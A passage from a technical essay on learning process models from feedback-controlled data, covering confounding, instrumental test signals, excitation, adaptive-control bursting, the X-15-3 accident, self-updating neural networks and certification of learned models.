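Both expressions contain v, so the disturbance is a confounder. A regression of y on u fits a straight line with slope cov(y, u)/var(u). Since r and v are independent, this is

slope = (b·var(r) − K·var(v)) / (var(r) + K²·var(v))

The table uses b = 2, K = 5 and var(v) = 1. With the heating fixed at its usual level, the temperature would have a standard deviation of 1 degree.

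| Variance of the test signal | Learned effect of heating (true value 2) | Standard deviation of the temperature, in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.56 | 1.8 |
| 2,500 | 1.98 | 9.1 |

Without a test signal, the learner fits a slope of −0.2, which implies that heating cools the room, because the heating was strongest when the room was slightly too cold. The slope equals −1/K, with K = 5, and comes from solving the thermostat's rule, u = −K·y, for y. Every point lies exactly on the line, so the fit looks perfect. A stricter thermostat with K = 50 would give a slope of −0.02, and heating would seem to have almost no effect.

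The slope is always a weighted average of b and −1/K, with weights var(r) and K²·var(v). *Closed-Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives a more general version for power grids. The current a factory draws depends on the voltage, but because of the rest of the grid, the voltage also depends on that current. Measurements therefore mix the factory's behaviour with the grid's.

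### Three years of heating data

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (*Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, 2022) encountered the problem in a real building. They had measurements from May 2019 to May 2022 from a three-room apartment in Switzerland, where water in ceiling panels heats or cools the rooms. They trained models to predict the room temperatures over three days from the weather and the heating power. An LSTM, a common type of neural network for time series, had an average error of 1.27 °C, compared with 1.79 °C for a simple model based on the physics of heat flow.

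The neural network forecast almost the same temperatures whether one room was heated, cooled or left alone, and sometimes it forecast a lower temperature with heating than with cooling. A linear statistical model with an average error of 1.35 °C predicted that heating the middle room would make it colder. A controller that planned with the neural network could switch the heating off to save energy, because the network would forecast that the rooms would stay just as warm.

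Di Natale and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned the combined behaviour of the room and its controller. Several controllers had run the apartment, but all aimed for a comfortable temperature and reacted to the weather in similar ways. Large east-facing windows also made the weather unusually important. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied the heating independently of the weather.

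Their fix was to build some physics into the network so that more heating always raises the predicted temperature. The three versions of this network had average errors of 1.17 to 1.25 °C, slightly better than the LSTM. Penalising physically wrong responses during training, without building in the physics, made them smaller but no less frequent. The built-in physics guarantees the direction of heating's effect, but the network still learns the size of that effect from the same logs, and accurate forecasts on those logs are weak evidence that the size is right.

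The process industries have known about such reversals for decades. In *Data Quality Over Quantity*, Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022) recount a 1991 example about a distillation column. Returning more condensed liquid, called reflux, to the column makes the top product purer. In the logs, however, higher reflux went with lower purity, because the controller and the operators increased the reflux whenever purity fell. Siang and colleagues advise engineers to check whether each controller was in automatic or manual mode when the data were recorded.

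### Using the test signal as an instrument

If engineers record the test signal, it does not have to overwhelm the disturbances. They can measure how r varies with the temperature and with the heating, and divide one by the other:

cov(y, r)/cov(u, r) = [b·var(r)/(1 + bK)] / [var(r)/(1 + bK)] = b

The disturbance drops out because it is unrelated to r. In the example, one extra unit from the test signal raises the total heating by only 1/11 of a unit, because the thermostat cuts back its own contribution. The temperature rises by 2/11 of a degree, so the ratio of the two increases is 2. With a test-signal variance of 2.5, where the regression showed no effect, 10,000 independent samples would give an estimate of b with a standard error of about 0.07.

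Statisticians call r an instrument. Using one counts as an intervention because the engineers set r independently of the room, for instance with a random number generator. The thermostat still controls the rest of the heating, but the calculation uses only the variation the engineers introduced.

The ratio is wrong if r is related to the disturbance, for example when an operator turns up the heating because the evening looks cold. It is also wrong if r affects the temperature by another route, such as a fan that starts whenever the test signal rises.

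When heat takes time to arrive, engineers can make the same comparison separately at each frequency. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) gives the output's response to r as S·G·r and the input's response as S·r, where G is the process, C is the controller and S = 1/(1 + GC). Dividing the output's response by the input's gives G.

Changes to the target temperature can also serve as a test signal. When Kennaway randomly varied the target in a second simulation, the correlation between the controller's output and the controlled variable rose from 0.002 to 0.72.

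### Excitation

Excitation is enough independent variation in a system's inputs for engineers to recover its cause-and-effect parameters from data. Suppose the heat arrives over two time steps, so that y(t) = b₁·u(t−1) + b₂·u(t−2) + v(t). If the heating never changes, engineers can recover at most the sum b₁ + b₂ from the log.

The condition of persistent excitation excludes such cases. In plain words, the input must keep varying so that no recent value is always a fixed combination of the others. Let R(τ) be the average of u(t)·u(t−τ). For a model that uses n past inputs, the n × n matrix with R(i − j) in row i and column j must have a non-zero determinant:

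det [R(i − j)] ≠ 0

For n = 2, the determinant is R(0)² − R(1)². Constant heating of 1 gives a determinant of 1 − 1 = 0, so it fails. Heating chosen independently at random around zero has R(1) = 0, which leaves a determinant of R(0)², so it passes. A sine wave generally passes for n = 2 but fails for n = 3, because each value of a sine wave can be calculated from the two before it.

In a control loop, u can pass this test and still be uninformative, because all its variation may come from the feedback. Suppose a room keeps a share A of its deviation x from one step to the next, and each unit of heating adds B:

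x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

where w is a new random disturbance at each step. The model needs independent variation in x and u together. With z = (x, u), the matrix E[z·zᵀ], which holds the average products of x and u, must have a non-zero determinant. Pedram and Tanaka (2020), in *Closed-loop Parameter Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, note that simple proportional feedback always fails. If u = −K·x, the determinant is proportional to K² − K² = 0.

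The log then determines only A − K·B, which is 0.5 when A = 0.9, B = 0.2 and K = 2. A room where heating does nothing (A = 0.5, B = 0) would produce the same log, and so would one where heating cools (A = 0.3, B = −0.1). *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) also warns that engineers may be unable to separate parameters with the controller on, even if they can determine them with it off.

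Something similar happens in diabetes treatment. People with type 1 diabetes usually inject insulin at meals, in doses almost proportional to the carbohydrates they eat, so insulin and carbohydrate intake vary together. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) compares two networks trained on six weeks of one patient's data. The plain network wrongly learned that insulin raises blood glucose. The other had an extra input stage that helped it learn the correct direction of each input's effect. Their typical errors for half-hour forecasts were nearly equal, at 21.43 and 21.67 mg/dl.

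Prendin and colleagues then used each network in a program that suggests corrective insulin doses, and replayed five after-meal periods in simulation. With the plain network, the program suggested no corrective doses, and glucose stayed in the target range 60.9% of the time. With the other network, time in range rose to 80.7%. Five periods from one patient are too few to estimate the benefit, but they show that networks with nearly equal accuracy can lead to different treatment.

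### Recovering the effect without a test signal

Engineers may have only old logs. Some methods can still recover b, but each replaces the test signal with an assumption.

Knowing the delay helps if disturbances are brief. Suppose heat takes two time steps to arrive and the thermostat reacts gently, so that y(t) = 2u(t−2) + v(t) and u(t) = −0.25y(t). If the disturbance v(t) is unrelated to earlier disturbances, it is also unrelated to the heating u(t−2), and regressing y(t) on u(t−2) gives the correct value of 2. But cold weather lasts, and if the disturbance has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, fading by the same factor with each further step, the regression gives about −2.1. Shao and colleagues' method for imitating an expert in gusty wind has a similar limit, since it assumes a maximum duration for the noise.

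Engineers can instead estimate the effect of the input together with a noise model, which describes how the disturbance develops over time. Li and colleagues tested this approach in a simulated grid with nine connection points, where the load was an electric motor and the only disturbance came from inside the motor. The true value of the motor's reactance, an electrical parameter, was 3.679. The estimate was 3.21 with the correct noise model, 1.15 with a wrong one, and 158.86 with a conventional method.

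The conventional method nevertheless estimated the motor's inertia at 2.057, close to the true value of 2, so an accurate estimate of one parameter was not evidence that the others were accurate. Li and colleagues also knew where the disturbance entered because they had added it themselves. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) points out that disturbances in real systems are often too complex to model precisely.

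Engineers can also get the missing information by changing the controller. In the room with A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, they can learn from the log of a thermostat with K = 2 that A − 2B = 0.5. If they switch to K = 1, they can learn that A − B = 0.7 and solve the two equations for A and B. This assumes that the room stayed the same and the disturbances remained unrelated from step to step. The new controller must also react differently from the old one, which it apparently did not in the Swiss apartment.

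Some methods use test signals that nobody recorded. The method in *Direct closed-loop identification of continuous-time systems using fixed-pole observer model* (2022) needs only the process's inputs and outputs, but assumes that some outside signal varied them enough. In *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks*, Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers (2016) separate two questions that are especially important in plants with many connected loops: whether signals and disturbances enter at places that could distinguish the possible models, and whether they varied enough in a particular recording. A longer recording can help only with the second.

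### Neural models of processes under feedback

A more flexible model does not remove the confounding, so Boroujeni and colleagues train a neural network on the test signal r instead of the measured input. The network learns how the whole loop responds to r, and the engineers then use the known controller to calculate how the process itself responds. For the heater, the loop's response is s = b/(1 + bK) = 2/11, which gives b = s/(1 − K·s) = 2.

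The design also guarantees that the controller used during data collection would stabilise the learned model. This guarantee matters when the process is unstable without control, because the model's predictions can then grow without limit when engineers run the model alone.

Boroujeni and colleagues compared three methods on a simulated robot that a controller steered towards a target. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the robot's position that each model explained when tested without the controller. A value of 1 is perfect.

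| Training method | Weak test signal | Strong test signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained on the measured input | 0.837 | 0.884 |
| Network containing a copy of the controller, trained on the measured input | 0.893 | 0.972 |
| Network containing a copy of the controller, trained on the test signal | 0.938 | 0.981 |

Training on the test signal helped most when the signal was weak. The strong signal improved every model but pushed the robot further off its path. Boroujeni and colleagues' proof that their method finds the true process, given enough data, applies only when the process and controller are linear and the chosen type of network can represent the loop. For other systems, they use an approximation that works best when the test signal is much stronger than the noise.

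The method also depends on accurate knowledge of the controller. In the heater example, an engineer who believed K was 4.9 instead of 5 would calculate b as 1.67 instead of 2. The instrument calculation avoids this problem because it uses the measured heating, not K.

### What a test signal costs

A test signal disturbs the quantity that the controller is supposed to keep steady. In the heater example, getting ordinary regression to give 1.98 requires a test signal so strong that the room's temperature varies nine times as much as with no thermostat. A much weaker signal is enough when it is used as an instrument. A signal with a variance of 2.5 raises the temperature's standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.30 degrees. Halving the signal's amplitude reduces this to 0.17 degrees, but the engineers then need four times as many samples for the same precision.

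Better design can't remove this trade-off entirely. Pedram and Tanaka prove that, for a simple linear system, a fixed limit on deviations and control effort also limits how much information each step can supply on average, whatever feedback rule the engineers choose.

Switching the controller off would remove the feedback from the data, but it is often unsafe. *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that engineers can hardly operate some plants without a controller, because the plants are unstable or their output drifts. With the controller on, engineers can collect data even from an unstable process, as long as the loop as a whole is stable. *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation* (2026) collects its data under this condition. For tests in working plants, Siang and colleagues recommend a detailed plan that limits disruption.

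Engineers can also stop the signal when the process leaves a safe range. The instrument calculation remains valid if they base this decision on earlier measurements and keep drawing each new value at random around zero.

With a test signal small enough to be safe, engineers mostly learn how the process behaves near its normal state. They can learn little about tyres that are about to skid from slight random changes in brake pressure on a dry road. Learning about the limits requires tests close to them, where an added signal is most dangerous, so a closed track or a test rig is a better place for these experiments than a public road. Random insulin doses would be hard to justify for a patient, so engineers depend more on medical knowledge of insulin's effects.

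Engineers can run such tests on a frozen model once, before approval, and then remove the signal. A self-updating model needs excitation for as long as it keeps learning. Without it, the model's parameters can drift until the loop oscillates in bursts.

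## Controllers that update their own model while running

Adaptive control is the long-established way to build a controller that keeps learning in service. It adds two programs to the ordinary feedback loop. The first, an identifier, compares recent commands with recent measurements to estimate the parameters of a simple model of the process. The second calculates the controller settings that would make this model behave as desired. Both run while the system operates, so the controller can adapt to changes in the process. Some designs skip the model and adjust the controller's settings directly.

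The identifier learns from data collected in a working control loop, so it has the problems of such data. Its mistakes also change the controller that produces the next data. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews several designs whose defects took time to notice and usually appeared as unexpected instability. It concludes that practitioners have had good reason to distrust adaptive control.

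One of these designs is the MIT rule, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for aircraft around 1960. It compares the process with a reference model, a simulated process that responds as the designers want. If e is the difference between the two outputs, the rule changes a controller setting θ in the direction that reduces e²:

dθ/dt = −γ·e·∂e/∂θ

The constant γ determines the speed of adaptation. When θ is a gain that multiplies the command, both e and ∂e/∂θ grow in proportion to the command, so doubling the command makes the adaptation four times as fast. If the process responds with a lag, adaptation that is too fast overshoots and oscillates. An aircraft's controller could therefore adapt smoothly in gentle manoeuvres and become unstable in a hard one.

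### Bursting

An adaptive controller can hold a process steady for a long time, oscillate violently for a moment and then settle again. Engineers call this bursting. A process with two parameters is enough to show the cause:

y' + c·y = b·u

Here y is the output, y' is its rate of change and u is the command. Let b and c both be 1. The designers want deviations from the set point r to decay as e^(−5t), which engineers describe as a closed-loop pole of −5. Deviations shrink if the pole is negative and grow if it is positive.

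The calculator uses its estimates b̂ and ĉ to compute the control law u = −k·y + m·r, with k = (5 − ĉ)/b̂ and m = 5/b̂. Correct estimates would give the desired pole. The actual pole is −(c + b·k), which here equals −(1 + k).

When the process is steady at its set point, y' is zero and the equation reduces to c·y = b·u. The measurements then determine only the ratio b/c, so every pair of estimates with that ratio fits them perfectly.

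| Estimates of b and c | Calculated k | Actual pole | Effect on a small deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | −5 | Shrinks as intended |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 49 | −50 | Shrinks ten times as fast as intended |
| −0.1 and −0.1 | −51 | +50 | Grows about 150-fold every tenth of a second |

At the set point, all three controllers also issue the same command, u = r, because m − k is 1 in each case. An observer could not tell them apart until something disturbed the process. Meanwhile, slight measurement noise can move the estimates from one pair of equal values to another, and no data correct the drift.

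The loop can become unstable before the estimates become negative if the real process has a delay that the model leaves out. With k = 4, the loop stays stable for delays of up to 0.47 seconds, but with k = 49 only up to 0.03 seconds.

With the pole at +50, a deviation of 0.001 would reach 22 within a fifth of a second if the actuator could keep up. The identifier can now learn from this movement. As the output's deviation grows, its rate of change is 50 times the deviation, and the command's deviation is 51 times the output's. The estimates must therefore satisfy 50 + ĉ = 51·b̂, which together with b̂ = ĉ gives the correct value of 1 for both. The calculator then returns to k = 4, the oscillation dies away, and the estimates can drift again.

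Engineers can stop the adaptation while the process is at its set point, often with a dead zone, which makes the identifier ignore errors smaller than the expected disturbances. Alternatively, they can supply excitation with a test signal for as long as the controller adapts.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, argues that the fault lies in what identifiers minimise, not in a particular algorithm. In a one-parameter case of the proof, suppose y = w·θ + d, where w is a measured input, the true θ is 2 and d is a disturbance. If w is 0.001 and d is 0.008, y is 0.010, exactly what θ = 10 would give with no disturbance. Any identifier that learns correctly from clean data will therefore settle on 10. If w then rises to 1, the model predicts 10 when the output is about 2.

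A smaller disturbance would not help, because an even smaller w would produce the same mistake. The worst-case error depends mainly on the size of the input and the range of values engineers allow for the estimate. Narrowing that range is a practical protection, but it also limits how far the controller can adapt. Tsakalis chose inputs and disturbances to do the most harm, so the proof does not show how often bursts occur.

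Dead zones can limit the errors if the process stays constant. They give no such guarantee if the process slowly changes, because the true parameters can change during a quiet period without affecting the measurements. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to this change. The resulting error appears only when the input changes. This is a problem because engineers mostly want adaptive control for processes that change.

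### Dynamics missing from the model

By 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers would always remain stable if engineers knew how many poles and zeros the process had, which is roughly the number of separate dynamic effects in it. Real machines also have small delays and flexible parts that practical models leave out.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a process with the transfer function

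2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

A transfer function describes how a process changes sine waves of different frequencies. The designers' model included only the slow factor, 2/(s + 1). Omitting the other factor looks harmless because it settles about fifteen times as fast.

The controller adjusted two settings, one that multiplies the command and another, the feedback gain, that multiplies the measured output. In the designers' model, the loop is stable with any amount of negative feedback. With the fast factor included, it becomes unstable once the feedback gain exceeds about 17. The simulations started far below that, at 0.65.

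| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | Settled |
| 0.3 | 5.59 × 10⁻⁶ sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 0.3 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ sin 5t | Unstable |
| 0 | Constant, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Unstable |

The instability comes from the rule that adjusts the settings. It multiplies the output error by a signal inside the controller and adds up the products over time. If the error is a·sin ωt and the signal is p + q·sin ωt, their product averages aq/2, so the setting keeps moving at that average rate for as long as the sine wave lasts. In the run with a constant disturbance, both factors are the measured output, so their product is a square. Because a square is never negative, the setting can move in only one direction and eventually passes the limit of 17, however small the disturbance.

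The process also delays a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second by half a cycle, so the adaptation reinforces the error it should remove.

Rohrs and colleagues analysed a wide class of adaptive algorithms and concluded that engineers could not use any of them with confidence. They added that filtering out high frequencies, as other researchers had suggested, would not solve the problem.

Anderson describes the example as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, but treats it as one of several failures that engineers can explain and avoid. The explanation again depends on what the model can learn from the data. A model with only the slow factor can delay a sine wave by at most a quarter of a cycle, but at 16.1 radians per second the process delays it by half a cycle. No parameter values can make the model fit, so adapting to data at that frequency is bound to go wrong. A constant command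 provides too little information to keep the settings from drifting.

Engineers can therefore adapt slowly, ignore errors no larger than the disturbances, and vary the commands at low frequencies, where the simple model is accurate. Tsakalis notes that later modifications keep all signals within bounds even without excitation, though bursts can still occur. This seems a good answer to the claim that adaptive control can never work. But protection that relies on suitable commands and small disturbances depends on operating conditions that nobody can fully determine before approval.

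### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A bomber released it at about 14 kilometres, and it climbed as high as 108 kilometres before gliding back to land. At high altitude, the air was so thin that the tail surfaces had almost no effect, and on re-entry their effect returned within seconds. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive control system, Honeywell's MH-96.

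NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 set its gain, the amount of tail movement it commanded for a given error:

1. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of pitch or roll, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
2. The system multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.
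3. A filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which the loop would start to become unstable.
4. If these oscillations exceeded a preset size, a motor reduced the gain. If they were smaller, it raised the gain.

The aircraft was meant to fly with the highest stable gain. The MH-96 used a small oscillation as a sign of how close the loop was to its stability limit, and did not estimate the aircraft's aerodynamics.

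The MH-96 flew 65 times, and only two lasting faults affected its performance. It damped the aircraft's motion earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s, and its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. In a simulator, pilots could still fly the aircraft with it after engineers had changed the aircraft's stability so much that nobody could control it without assistance. But for most phases of flight, pilots rated the two systems about equally. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh judged from the flights that adaptive systems offered "no substantial improvement in handling qualities", although they considered the MH-96 better outside the atmosphere.

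The gain often missed its target. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements contained some of the frequencies that the filter selected, so the system reduced the gain needlessly. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, and the gain then rose past the stable limit.

Slack in the mechanical linkages caused another problem, similar to bursting. In calm flight, small corrections did not move the tail. With no oscillation to limit it, the gain slowly rose until a larger movement took up the slack, and the controls shook. Engineers largely eliminated the shaking before the flights by slowing the actuators and making the gain fall faster. But on two flights, a pitch correction moved the tail surfaces to their limits. These surfaces also controlled roll, so the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

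On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 on a flight planned to reach about 76 kilometres. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that, one minute after launch, electrical arcing began in the motor of a wingtip experiment. Nobody had tested this equipment under flight conditions, because NASA did not require such tests for equipment it considered non-critical. The electrical noise lasted almost three minutes. Thompson and Welsh report that it repeatedly drove the gains below their proper level and delayed their recovery.

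According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, a planned rocking of the wings then became two or three times too large, and the aircraft's heading began to drift. The heading was 15 degrees off at the top of the climb, and half a minute later the aircraft was descending at right angles to its path. The control room had no display of heading, and a controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape" about half a minute before he reported a spin.

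Adams came out of the spin at 36 kilometres, upside down and diving at nearly five times the speed of sound, but with a good chance of pulling out. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, which prevented its gain from falling as quickly as it needed to in the thickening air. By Barshi and colleagues' timeline, it drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and the aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later. Adams died in the crash. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident that killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

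The original accident board attributed the heading error to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, and the break-up to the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the arcing and on ground control's failure to abort the flight despite clear signs of malfunction. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb. They concluded that the final oscillation would probably not have occurred if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required. Adaptation therefore probably destroyed the aircraft, but it was one of several causes of the accident.

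In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of control effectiveness on the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the top of the climb and entered a spin, and the gain began to oscillate. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin.

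They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the same flight despite the same failure. The new controller measures more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did. Unlike the MH-96, it also accounts for the coupling between pitch, roll and yaw, builds on a conventional controller with settings for ten points along the planned flight, and limits how large the adaptive parameters can become.

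The new design also accounts for actuator limits. When a tail surface has moved as far as it can, the aircraft cannot match the reference model even if every parameter is right. A simpler adaptive controller would respond to this error by raising its gains further. The new design calculates how much of the error comes from the limit and adapts only to the rest.

The 80% figure is an assumption. Thompson and Welsh describe a different kind of fault, in which noise lowered the gains but both tail surfaces still worked. The simulation therefore shows one failure that could have produced much of what happened. A later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious and describes how events "might have led" to the crash. The comparison also does not show how much of the improvement came from better adaptation, because the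 conventional part of the controller changed too. The simulation covered one flight path and one fault, which is far too little to support the earlier paper's claim that a modern controller would have flown all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights safely.

The accident resulted from a failure of adaptation rather than a spurious correlation, because the MH-96 had no training data from which to learn a misleading cue. Its engineers had chosen the oscillation as a measure of stability for sound physical reasons, but the measure stopped working when noise and saturated actuators interfered.

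### Neural networks that keep learning

Like any adaptive controller, a self-updating neural network can drift when its data contain too little information. It can also learn a new spurious correlation after approval. It has many more parameters than the controllers above, and changing a single parameter usually affects the output in many situations.

This sharing of parameters causes forgetting, in which training on new data makes a model worse at something it did well before. Suppose a car predicts the deceleration its brakes can achieve as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the inputs are (1, 0.5) on a dry road and (0.5, 1) on snow. The model correctly predicts 8 metres per second squared on the dry road and 2 on snow. The owner then fits winter tyres, which raise the achievable deceleration on snow to 3 but leave it at 8 on the dry road.

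If the car updates by gradient descent during a snowy month, both weights move in proportion to the snow inputs until the prediction for snow reaches 3. The weights rise by 0.4 and 0.8, which also raises the prediction for dry road by 0.8, to 8.8, even though the update used no recordings from dry roads. On the first dry day, at 20 metres per second and with the half-second delay from the earlier braking example, the car will brake 32.7 metres from an obstacle, when it needs 35 to stop.

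Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, by penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, or by freezing most of the network. The training method also affects forgetting. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning preserved earlier skills better than supervised training when both reached similar performance on a new task. Their experiments covered language models and a robot controller. Models forgot more when training moved their outputs on the new task further from those of the original model.

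Training that improves a network's results on familiar data can worsen its results in unfamiliar conditions, as it did for the small DINOv3 network in Wang and colleagues' driving tests. That training took place before use. A car that trained itself in the same way on the road could become less robust to unfamiliar weather and light without anyone running the tests that would reveal this.

Updating a network for a long time can also reduce its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks eventually learned new ones no better than a shallow network. A controller that adapted well in its first month might therefore adapt poorly after several years.

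"Drift" can also mean gradual change in the process, and an updating model can adapt to such a change when it should raise an alarm. Suppose a monitor sounds an alarm when a bearing's temperature differs from a running average by more than 5 °C, and the average moves 1% of the way towards each new reading. If a failing bearing warms by 0.01 °C per reading, the average never lags by more than about 1 °C, so the bearing can heat up by 100 °C over 10,000 readings without an alarm. A monitor with a frozen average would report the fault after about 500 readings, but it might also raise false alarms every summer as the surrounding air warms.

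### Training on its own outputs

A model's outputs can determine which data it receives next. Suppose the self-updating braking program never brakes harder than its stored deceleration, which fell to about 5.4 on a slippery road. When the road dries, the program still brakes at 5.4 and measures 5.4, so there is no error to correct. The stored figure can fall but never rise, and the car keeps braking earlier than necessary.

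The effect is more dangerous when a model supplies its own labels. When the floor marking and the obstacle's shape disagreed, the warehouse detector followed the marking with only 68% confidence. Engineers could have taken this low confidence as a warning and had a person check those images, which include 45 of the 50 errors the detector makes per 1,000 images.

Suppose the detector instead labels new images itself and retrains on them. Its labels always match the marking, so the marking predicts them perfectly and training keeps increasing the marking's weight. The shape loses its influence, and the detector's confidence approaches 100% even when the cues disagree, so low confidence no longer warns of possible errors. Its real accuracy in this warehouse is still 95%, although a test that used the detector's own labels would give 100%.

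Models that train on data they have accepted themselves can also become too narrow. For example, a fault monitor might raise an alarm when a normally distributed measurement is more than two standard deviations from its average, which happens for 4.6% of fault-free readings. Every month, the monitor recalculates the standard deviation from the readings that caused no alarm. These leave out the extremes, so the new standard deviation is smaller and the limits tighten. After one update the false alarm rate is 7.9%, and after many it settles at about 15%, although nothing in the plant has changed.

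Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed a related effect in 2024. When they repeatedly trained generative models on the output of earlier versions, rare cases disappeared first. In a vehicle or a medical device, rare cases are often the ones that matter for safety.

Fresh measurements and labels from outside the model, such as the human takeovers in Guo and colleagues' robot experiments, can break these loops.

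### What updating gains when the process changes

A frozen controller can also become dangerous if the process changes. For example, the process y' − y = b·u is unstable without control, as some aircraft are. With b = 1, a feedback gain of k = 6 gives the desired pole of −5. If damage reduces b by 80%, the pole moves to 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.2, and deviations take 25 times as long to die out. If damage reduces b by 85%, the pole moves to +0.1, so deviations grow and the frozen controller no longer stabilizes the vehicle.

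A controller that identifies the new value of b can restore the pole to −5 by raising k to 30 after the 80% loss, or 40 after the 85% loss. Damage tends to make the vehicle move, which supplies the excitation that was missing at the set point. But the identifier has to estimate the new value before the vehicle leaves the range in which it can recover. The larger gain also requires at least five times the actuator movement, which the damaged vehicle may not have.

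Drone flights have shown that a learned model can adapt quickly when engineers restrict what it may change. Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology described one such system, Neural-Fly, in 2022. They trained a neural network on 12 minutes of flight data to learn how wind forces vary with a drone's motion, then froze the network. In flight, the drone updated only the weights that combine the network's outputs, so it could adjust to a new wind within moments. It followed its path accurately in winds of up to 12 metres per second, about twice the strongest wind in the training data.

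This design changes few enough parameters for the stability proofs of adaptive control to apply, and the frozen network retains what it learned in training. But because the network is frozen, the drone can adapt only to forces that some combination of the network's outputs can describe. A broken propeller might produce forces outside that range, and updating the weights on those outputs would then find only the closest available fit, which could be a poor one.

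## What engineers can and cannot check before approving a learned model

A frozen model gives engineers a fixed object to examine before approval. They can read and judge the learned rules in only a few kinds of model. A neural network contains only numbers, so engineers need indirect evidence about it, such as summaries of its behaviour, mathematical proofs and tests.

### Tracing a requirement to the implementation

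In conventional aviation engineering, designers start with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and component, and show that the requirements at each level cover those at the level above. An inspector can trace the requirements in either direction. In the earlier braking rule, for example, an inspector can trace the stopping-distance formula back to the requirement to stop before the obstacle.

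The FAA concludes that learning breaks these links. Training produces the model directly, so designers cannot derive detailed requirements for it, and nobody can trace thousands of network weights to a higher-level requirement. Even in the small forklift detector, the weight on the floor marking can be traced only to the training images, not to any requirement.

The FAA therefore considers the existing guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate for learned models. Engineers can still use conventional methods to check that the installed program computes the network's arithmetic correctly. Failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part could fail and what would follow, is harder because engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. According to the FAA, the largest challenge is assuring "innocuity", which roughly means that anything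 a system does beyond its intended function causes no unacceptable harm.

Requirements on the training data can restore part of the chain. The National Academies want engineers to specify how much data a component needs and in what ways the data must vary. For example, engineers might require that half of all obstacles in the training images stand on bare floor. An inspector who counted the warehouse images would find 25 obstacles on bare floor for every 475 on hatched floor, and could reject the data before anyone trained a model. This check works only for features that someone thought to specify and label.

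### Models that people can read

In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one program produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using the rule to decide on admission could have sent home people who needed that care.

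The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers were sure that these had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment, which could have produced a similar pattern. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the asthma pattern as a single negative weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

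A neural network has no single weight that shows how asthma affects the prediction. Its first layer mixes asthma with the other inputs, later layers mix the results again, and the effect of asthma can differ from patient to patient. Someone could change the asthma entry in a patient's record and see how the prediction changed, but only if they thought to test asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up separate contributions:

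log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

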